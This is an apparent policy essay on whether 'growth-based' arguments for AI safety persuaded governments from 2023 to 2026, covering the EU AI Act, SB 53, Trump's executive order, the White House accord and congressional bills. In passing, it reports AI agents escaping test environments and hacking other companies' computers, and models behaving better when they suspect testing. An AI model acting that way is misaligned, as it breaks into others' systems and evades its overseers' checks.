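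Pacing may also be commercially attractive. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepts that calls for it may be sincere, but argues that the leading companies would benefit from time to deal with problems their models' rapid progress has created.

### An accelerationist case for going slower

Some people who want rapid progress have come to favour pacing. The writer Venkatesh Rao sums up his thesis in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a soldiers' saying, which means that hurrying causes mistakes that lose more time than the hurry saved. Rao has not joined the safety movement. Four days after the essay first appeared in September 2026, he published another that mocked effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety research, for promising to solve the problem.

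Going slower can be faster overall if it prevents long enough interruptions. Suppose one company releases a model every four months but loses six months to repairs and investigations after every third release. It produces three models in 18 months, or 15 in seven and a half years. A company that takes five months over each model and avoids the interruptions produces 18 in that time. If each interruption lasted only two weeks, the first company would stay ahead, with about 21 models. OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks, though some of its largest training runs stayed on hold for longer. On that evidence, accidents have not yet delayed a company long enough for the slogan to hold.

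An accident that turned the public against the entire industry could do much more damage. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a forum post, argues that any accelerationist with a long time horizon should accept reasonable safety measures now, because a disaster could lead to open-ended restrictions. But its main example is nuclear power, and accidents were only part of the reason nuclear power declined.

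Others think slowing down could make progress less smooth. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the reasons people give for not slowing down. If companies stop training new models but keep buying chips, the next model may be a much bigger leap. For example, if the computing power used for the largest model normally grows fourfold each year, a company that skips a year could make a 16-fold jump when it resumes. Pacing would avoid this only if it limited the size of the jump as well as the length of the delay.

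Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, similarly distinguishes pacing from stopping in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026). He thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, while pacing means going faster or slower depending on how well society can cope. But nobody has settled how pacing would work, so opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits it might not bring.

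### Ball's milder complaint

The policy analyst Dean Ball doesn't dismiss the risks of AI, but he thinks safety advocates have neglected its benefits. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), he complains that people who warn about AI describe these benefits in "ill-defined" phrases such as "curing disease". He praises *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay in which Amodei tried to describe what powerful AI could achieve, including a century of scientific progress in about a decade.

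Ball's complaint matters for growth-based arguments because nobody can judge whether a month of delay is worthwhile without some idea of what that month would have produced. Advocates can answer it by being more specific, as Amodei tried to be. The complaint also applies to Andreessen, who names a few causes of death that AI might prevent but doesn't estimate how many lives it would save or when.

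### After the accidents of 2026

At Davos in January 2026, before the accidents, Sacks called the fear of AI a "self-inflicted injury", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). By August he had left his White House post, and the Hugging Face attack had not softened his views. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead without such limits.

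Queues for testing are a reasonable worry. If an agency can test four models a month and companies submit five, the backlog after a year is 12 models, or a three-month wait. A high threshold for testing would help, because few companies train frontier models. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is weak, because the signs of a dangerous model are less clear than those of a dirty kitchen.

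Sacks also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". This is a better argument than the one about queues, and Buterin shares the worry behind it. If AI gives its owners enormous power, a rule that leaves it with a few approved companies could be dangerous even if every model passed its tests. Amodei answers that open models only partly solve this, because people still need expensive computers to run them. He also says he wants rules with room for open models. Sacks's slogan leaves out the risk that criminals can download open models too.

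Business leaders outside the AI companies have joined the opposition. Ravi Kumar S, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) in September. *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) describes the e/acc movement as mostly dead, with few mentions on social media or popular technology podcasts. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht accuses accelerationists of "regulatory nihilism", meaning they have opposed rules without offering any of their own. He still thinks safety advocates should want them to remain in the debate.

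Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far AI will go. Albergotti describes Sacks as seeing gradual improvement and healthy competition, with people still supervising most tasks. Barnett, who defends acceleration, wants governments to handle AI with the tools they use for other policies, without a special framework built around extinction. Those views are reasonable if AI remains a technology that people can correct as they go. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that many opponents of pacing imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards but much slower than its supporters expect. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself within a year or two would be much less confident that mistakes could be fixed later, even if they valued growth as highly as Andreessen does.

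## Which of these arguments did governments adopt from 2023 to 2026?

Between 2023 and 2026, governments borrowed from both safety advocates and accelerationists. Officials can borrow an argument cheaply, by putting it in a speech, or they can commit something to it. Four grades of adoption, from weakest to strongest, help to separate these cases:

1. Official language: a speech, strategy or declaration gives the argument as a reason.
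2. An institution: a government gives a body or an official the job that the argument calls for.
3. Money: a government sets aside funds for that purpose.
4. A binding rule: companies must comply or face a penalty.

This section grades an argument only if officials gave it as a reason for the measure, because governments often pass a rule to prevent harm and mention growth in the press release. The grades measure how far a government committed itself, not how much it achieved, so a law nobody enforces may be graded above a well-funded institute that does more good.

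### Trust and prosperity, 2023–24

Britain's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, states the trust argument unusually directly: people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it, which reduces demand and holds back innovation. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles, the first of which was safety, security and robustness. But the government adopted the argument only in official language, since it created no new regulator and did not put the principles into law.

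Soon afterwards, Britain put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became its AI Safety Institute (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Fear of the most capable models played a larger part in this decision. In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm. The declaration also opened with AI's potential to increase prosperity, and presented safe design as the way to realise it.

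President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit began. It made a similar link between benefits and safety, but it also required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of its safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so the rule's legal basis was national defence, not growth. His administration also set up an American AI Safety Institute, which Congress gave about $10 million in its first year, less than a tenth of what Britain had committed.

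The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the strongest adoption of the trust argument. The purposes listed in its first article include promoting the uptake of "trustworthy" AI and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, and the EU can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. European lawmakers had given the same reason for their privacy law, and the number of new apps fell sharply after it.

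Other politicians used growth to argue against the Act. France had proposed extending it to general-purpose models, but 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in calling for companies to regulate themselves. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Kraus quotes a warning from Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, that the Act "could kill Mistral". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses to reduce the burden on businesses. When politicians justify a law by its economic benefits, opponents can easily attack it once companies complain of its costs.

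Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 used the argument about military trust. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that agencies adopt AI slowly when they are unsure it is safe, so making it trustworthy would speed up adoption. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. It also told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, which became much more important two years later.

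### The veto of SB 1047

California came close to passing a stricter law in 2024. Under Senate Bill 1047, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Opponents said the bill would harm start-ups and open models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

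Newsom mentioned innovation in his veto message, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But he gave more space to the objection that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored it could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

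The governor's stated reasons may not have been his real ones, and the industry had lobbied him hard. Still, he evidently thought it politically safer to criticise the bill for protecting people badly than for slowing growth. He asked experts to help find a better approach, and signed a milder bill a year later.

### Vance in Paris

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting rule. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley summit. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. Sacks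 made a similar accusation against Anthropic eight months later.

Journalists paid less attention to a line near the end, in which Vance denied that "all concerns about safety go out the window" and added that "focus matters". He had already promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to stop hostile governments from acquiring dangerous capabilities. He also used the trust argument against restrictive regulation, calling for international rules that would create trust between countries by fostering AI rather than strangling it.

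Vance rejected the word "safety" and most of the rules associated with it, but he kept the concerns that were relevant to rivalry with China. His position could be useful to advocates who wanted better protection for model weights, but not to those who wanted limits on what American companies built.

### Security, standards and innovation

A few days after the summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June, its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the work continued under the new names. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has agreed with major developers to test models before release for dangers involving cyberattacks, pathogens and chemical weapons, using a process that began under Biden. In July 2025, the British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

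Other work stopped. The British institute, which had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". CAISI gained the task of resisting other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The White House also recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Kraus traces this to some Republicans' belief that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy.

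People worried mainly about catastrophic risk lost little from the new names, since "security" still covers their concern, and the change may have saved the institutes. But "security" doesn't cover bias as "safety" did, so people worried that a biased program will reject their loan application lost support in government.

The change went well beyond two institutes. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct that mentioned biological threats and models that copy themselves. Its June 2025 *Statement on AI for Prosperity* does not contain the word "safety". Kraus blames Trump's influence, competition with China, lobbying and AI's growing commercial success. Lobbying and commercial success mattered before Trump's election, as France's change of position in 2023 shows.

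### The Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, was the clearest test of whether an administration hostile to regulation would accept growth-based arguments. Most of the plan is about building faster. It includes a section on removing red tape and calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

But the plan also contains two of the advocates' arguments almost word for word. The first is that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems and on making them robust to attack. The second is that adoption is slow in fields such as healthcare partly because of distrust and a lack of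 clear standards for managing risk. The plan also recommends better methods for testing AI and gives CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for risks to national security.

These passages gave existing agencies new work, so they count as more than language. They came with no budget, because the White House can't spend money Congress has not approved. Five months later, Rosenblatt and Berg were still unhappy with the Pentagon's spending.

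### Disclosure laws in three states

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The largest developers must publish their safety protocols and must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and requires planning for a public computing centre that researchers and start-ups could use. Newsom presented the law as a way to build public trust while the industry kept growing. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to influence AI policy in other states and countries.

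New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The New York law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed SB 315, another transparency law, in early 2026.

These laws are binding but require little. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns in about an hour. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, says advocates focused on transparency because it prepared governments to act later and "felt like all that was possible". Legislators passed the laws because they feared catastrophic harm, but limited them out of concern for growth. Small companies are exempt from the main duties, and nobody needs permission to release a model.

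### Claude Mythos Preview

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, where Britain had used "Safety" and France "Action" in the name. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of its seven themes. Leaders were giving safety less emphasis at these summits, but policy did not entirely follow what they said there.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, Tom's Hardware reports. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Some officials began publicly discussing an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the White House soon ruled that out.

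Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked parts of it. He signed a revised version on 2 June, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary system for developers to share such models with the government before release.

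The government would get up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners could then repair their systems before the public had access. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the system voluntary while others were pushing to make it compulsory.

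Growth-based arguments are meant to settle trade-offs like the choice between a 30-day and a 90-day wait. If an accident would set AI back by ten years, a 90-day wait for every frontier model is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least about 2.5 percentage points. A 30-day wait has to lower it by only about 0.8 points. Nobody published an estimate of how much either wait would lower the chance, so the choice seems to have depended on bargaining.

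The order also steered grant money towards companies that build AI to find software flaws, and directed agencies to help states and local governments get defensive tools. This is the clearest American example of public money for the kind of technology Buterin wants to speed up. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers who summarised the order for clients, call the order "light-touch". Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), regards it as the Trump administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. CAISI had been doing such tests all along, but under agreements that attracted little attention.

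It is uncertain whether companies can really refuse. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this among the questions still open in late July, just before the agencies' deadline.

### The White House accord

More incidents followed over the summer. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had left a test environment and entered other organisations' computers without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar failures. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

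- internal controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. The trust argument was common at the signing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also stressed the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

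Four of the six signatories had made similar promises to Biden in July 2023, including outside testing before release. The accord was more specific about auditors and boards, and this time the government followed up. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October Trump created the force under Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and that its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary. In December the force and the companies agreed on their first deadlines. Companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

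A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making one, and to check that it matches what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Those officials could investigate a company that promises an audit and doesn't carry it out.

### Bills in Congress

Congress took up AI safety in earnest in September 2026. LaCasse describes negotiations on a safety bill between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears of losing control of AI was reportedly the main reason for the talks. In mid-September, agreement was still far off because Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from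 erecting guardrails* (2026).

Anthropic also wanted a law, but not the strictest one proposed. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Its detailed text was a better guide to what the company would accept than the company's comparison with aviation. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and private evaluators would not have needed a licence, as they would have under Amodei's June proposal. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but after safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

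Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they plan to require independent testing of advanced systems once they take control in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by early December. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

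| Proposal | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff based inside the companies | Lets officials limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and his colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official, so the "voluntary" reviews may already be hard to refuse. They prefer the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, by which time a company that releases a new model every four months would have released four more.

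The president could also veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the threat of a veto will force Democrats to settle for light rules.

Abroad, governments were still mostly issuing declarations. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. The United States and China did not sign. The title restored the word "safety" 21 months after France hosted the summit at which Vance dismissed the subject.

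### How far each argument got

The table gives the highest grade that each of the five growth-based arguments reached, with the prevention of mass harm added for comparison.

| Framing | Best example | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trust increases the use of AI | EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding rule |
| Safety prevents a backlash | No clear example | None |
| Safety improves the product | Action Plan's research programme on interpretability and control, 2025 | Institution |
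| Defensive technology protects people | Grants for finding software flaws, 2026 | Money |
| Safety helps win a race | National security memorandum, 2024 | Institution |
| Safety prevents mass harm | California's SB 53, 2025 | Binding rule |

Some of these grades are debatable. The Action Plan's research programme was also meant to help the United States win the AI race. Controls on chip exports are binding, but American officials adopted them mainly to hold China back, not to slow American companies for safety's sake. The AI Act has several purposes, and Europeans might have passed it to protect fundamental rights even if they hadn't expected it to increase the use of AI.

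The backlash row is the most surprising, because advocates use that argument so often. Officials may avoid it because they would have to predict an accident and then admit that they might overreact to it, which is harder for a politician to say than for a think tank.

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier models are based mainly on fear of mass harm. Growth-based arguments helped keep institutes open and direct some research money, and they made the rules lighter.

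### Persuasion or events

For the 15 months from January 2025 to April 2026, advocates framed their arguments in the Trump administration's own terms. In return, they got passages on interpretability and testing in the Action Plan, and an institute survived under a new name. Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the president signed an order that set up classified tests and a period of government review before models are released.

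Individual politicians also changed their positions. In April 2025 Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. By September 2026 he was helping to negotiate a safety bill. A series of incidents in which AI models broke into other people's computers seems more likely to have changed his mind than anything advocates said in between. A bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 would have suspended some state AI laws, Pillsbury notes, but none of December's three bills would override a stricter state law.

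Events influenced governments more than persuasion did, but not always in the same direction. ChatGPT's release in 2022 led to both an open letter calling for a pause and a rush of investment. In January 2025, DeepSeek's success made American politicians more eager to build quickly. Mythos could have had the same effect, since an AI that finds thousands of software flaws is also an excellent weapon. It led to tests instead partly because people had spent years explaining why models should be tested.

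Earlier policies also determined what the government could do. CAISI already had agreements with the companies, and Biden had directed the NSA in his memorandum to prepare classified tests of hacking ability. Sixty days would have been very little time to start from nothing. Persuasion mattered again during the drafting of the order, when Sacks helped cut the review period by two thirds.

The Mythos episode was partly the result of a safety policy. Anthropic tested the model, decided it was too dangerous to release and publicly explained why. A company that didn't test for dangerous abilities might have sold the model, and officials would then have learned about those abilities only after people had been harmed.

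The events of 2026 are also relevant to the warning that an accident will lead to harsh, hasty laws. None of the incidents that companies disclosed that summer caused a catastrophe, and the first response was a voluntary accord that the companies gladly signed. Bills that would let officials block models or limit their progress appeared about two months later, after an election. If Congress passes one of them, it will have acted more slowly than legislatures usually do in a panic, and it will have had three competing drafts to choose from.

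## Do these arguments concede too much?

Some of the people most worried about AI think safety advocates were wrong to start arguing in terms of growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to stop companies from training more powerful models until scientists know how to make them safe. Lifland's AI Futures Project and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also want much more caution than any government has required. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, worries less about extinction than about the power of the companies that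 build AI.

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction think growth-based arguments help pass small safety measures but make large ones harder to pass. An advocate who tells a minister that a safety test is good for growth has accepted growth as the standard for judging safety measures, and a long slowdown in AI development would do badly by that standard.

### When safety costs growth

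If an accident would set AI back by ten years, as in the earlier illustrations, a five-year slowdown is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 50 percentage points. Few politicians think the chance is that high even without a slowdown.

Longer delays are easier to justify if the accident would kill everyone. In Bostrom's simplest model, one person in 40 dies in each year of waiting, so a wait of n years benefits people alive today only if

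(chance of a good outcome after the wait) × 0.975ⁿ > (chance of a good outcome now).

The table shows how far the risk of catastrophe would have to fall for the wait to be worthwhile.

| Risk if developers launch now | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 16% | Below 9% | No fall is enough |
| 50% | Below 47% | Below 43% | Below 36% |
| 80% | Below 79% | Below 77% | Below 74% |

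An argument about benefits can justify a ten-year slowdown only to someone who already thinks the risk is high. If the risk is 80%, almost any progress on safety is worth the wait, but if it is 20%, even perfect safety would not make up for the deaths during a ten-year delay. Advocates hope to win over politicians by talking about growth, but most of those politicians think the risk is low, so the argument gives them no reason to support the slowdown PauseAI wants. Counting future generations would justify longer waits, but growth-based arguments were supposed to make that unnecessary.

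Advocates can reply that they don't have to defend every safety measure for the same reason. They can support a month of testing because it protects growth, and a longer slowdown because reducing the danger is worth the lost growth. These positions are consistent as long as they never promised that safety wouldn't reduce growth.

### Amodei's path

Amodei has kept talking about AI's benefits while asking for increasingly demanding measures. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety work. In June 2026 he asked for compulsory testing, and in September he asked the whole industry to slow down. In November he outlined the law he wanted.

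Both pacing essays begin with medicine. In the first, Amodei predicts "a world of abundance and empowerment" and mentions that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In the second, he recalls starting out as a biologist who hoped to find better treatments for diseases that had affected his family.

He then argues from danger rather than growth. He had become convinced that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

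In September he proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian ones. The November essay turned this into principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally.
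- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government could hold back models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

Amodei still rejects a pause, but these measures go far beyond disclosure. His example shows that a person can start with modest requests and later make much larger ones. It is weaker evidence that the modest requests led to the larger ones, because he attributes the change to what AI models did in 2026.

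### Six weeks or three days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Lotz quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. The two men are measuring different things, since a six-week delay may lose Anthropic a good part of its commercial lead and still hardly change when the world faces a dangerous system.

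The three-day delay is also very small by the growth-based standard. If an accident would set progress back ten years, the delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Critics would say the delay is so small because it does so little. But Anthropic meant to use the six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that work could reduce the risk by more than the postponement does.

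Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland rates this more highly. If a 14-day wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, he expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was much less impressed. In September he had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the slower speed from 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver has to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models will follow once AI is improving itself, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

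Lifland calls the essay "a step in the right direction" and supports the risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. His main disagreements are that he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and that he thinks making the risk very small probably requires international coordination. Amodei would limit speed by holding back models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers instead to cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle whether a particular model is safe enough.

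Mowshowitz also supports parts of the plan. He strongly agrees that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he thinks Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since otherwise Anthropic could not justify building frontier models.

### Settling for cheap measures

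Critics also say that growth-based arguments steer advocates towards measures that cost little, or that make products more reliable without reducing catastrophic risk. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei urged governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". Mowshowitz's response, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, mostly accepts the principle but complains that Anthropic used it against SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which Mowshowitz considered remarkably surgical already. Anthropic did press for a weaker bill in 2024, but after legislators amended it, the company said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

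A poll gives some evidence that mild proposals take support away from strong ones. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It found that 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% wanted the ban when the alternative came with safeguards. Campaigners for a ban therefore have a reason to worry about allies who offer safeguards.

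The same poll shows why those allies exist. Voters preferred compulsory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A ban was therefore popular only when safety standards were not offered as an alternative.

The best reply to this criticism is that modest measures can make stronger ones possible. When President Trump ordered tests of frontier models in 2026, officials could build on voluntary agreements with the companies. Embedded evaluators might make a slowdown possible in the same way, because governments can't enforce a limit on research inside a company unless someone can see the research. Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to go slower. The danger is that legislators will think a disclosure law has solved the problem, but this doesn't seem to have happened so far,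 since the bills now before Congress go much further than the state laws.

Even people who want far more caution disagree about how much to demand. In the autumn of 2026, the writer Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, criticised activists who focus on persuading individual companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a strategy he called SURA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people building something that might kill everyone should stop, unless they have a very good reason not to, and should tell others to stop too.

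*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause in which a company would stop research on new capabilities, invite others to join it, and resume if nobody did. Meanwhile, its researchers would work on alignment and on products. Customers would still get improvements based on existing models, so the pause would sacrifice much less abundance than closing the company would. It would also be temporary, which makes it more attractive to companies but less adequate for people who think alignment will take many years.

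### Accidents that leave no lessons

Three Mile Island and the airliner crashes are useful precedents only for accidents that people survive and learn from. MIRI's researchers think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, so no one would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart of MIRI, who objects that AI companies predict superhuman AI within a few years while implying that this leaves enough time for trial and error.

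Amodei answers that developers can learn from small failures first. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves, and studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

The attack on Hugging Face supports him in one respect, since it exposed a serious fault while the damage was still small. But the lessons came slowly. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, agents first broke loose inside OpenAI in May and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, but the public didn't learn until August, about three months after the agents first broke loose, that the incident had been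 much worse than the company had suggested.

Legislation takes longer still. In September 2026, Amodei said he feared an internet-wide attack within six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028. If his forecast is right, the serious accident could happen before the law inspired by the minor one takes effect.

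A deeper disagreement is whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. Amodei assumes many will. One reason for doubt is that some models already behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so a more capable system might fail without warning. Comparisons with aviation can't settle this for either side, because aircraft don't behave differently when they are inspected.

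### Which messages persuade people

Defenders of growth-based arguments say that a coalition needs premises its members share, and that raising alarm has already failed. The 2023 letter calling for a pause did not produce one, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

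In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), asking them to choose the most and least compelling from sets of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. This supports the view that talk of extinction doesn't mobilise people, but it doesn't show that messages about growth would do better, because growth wasn't one of the six themes tested.

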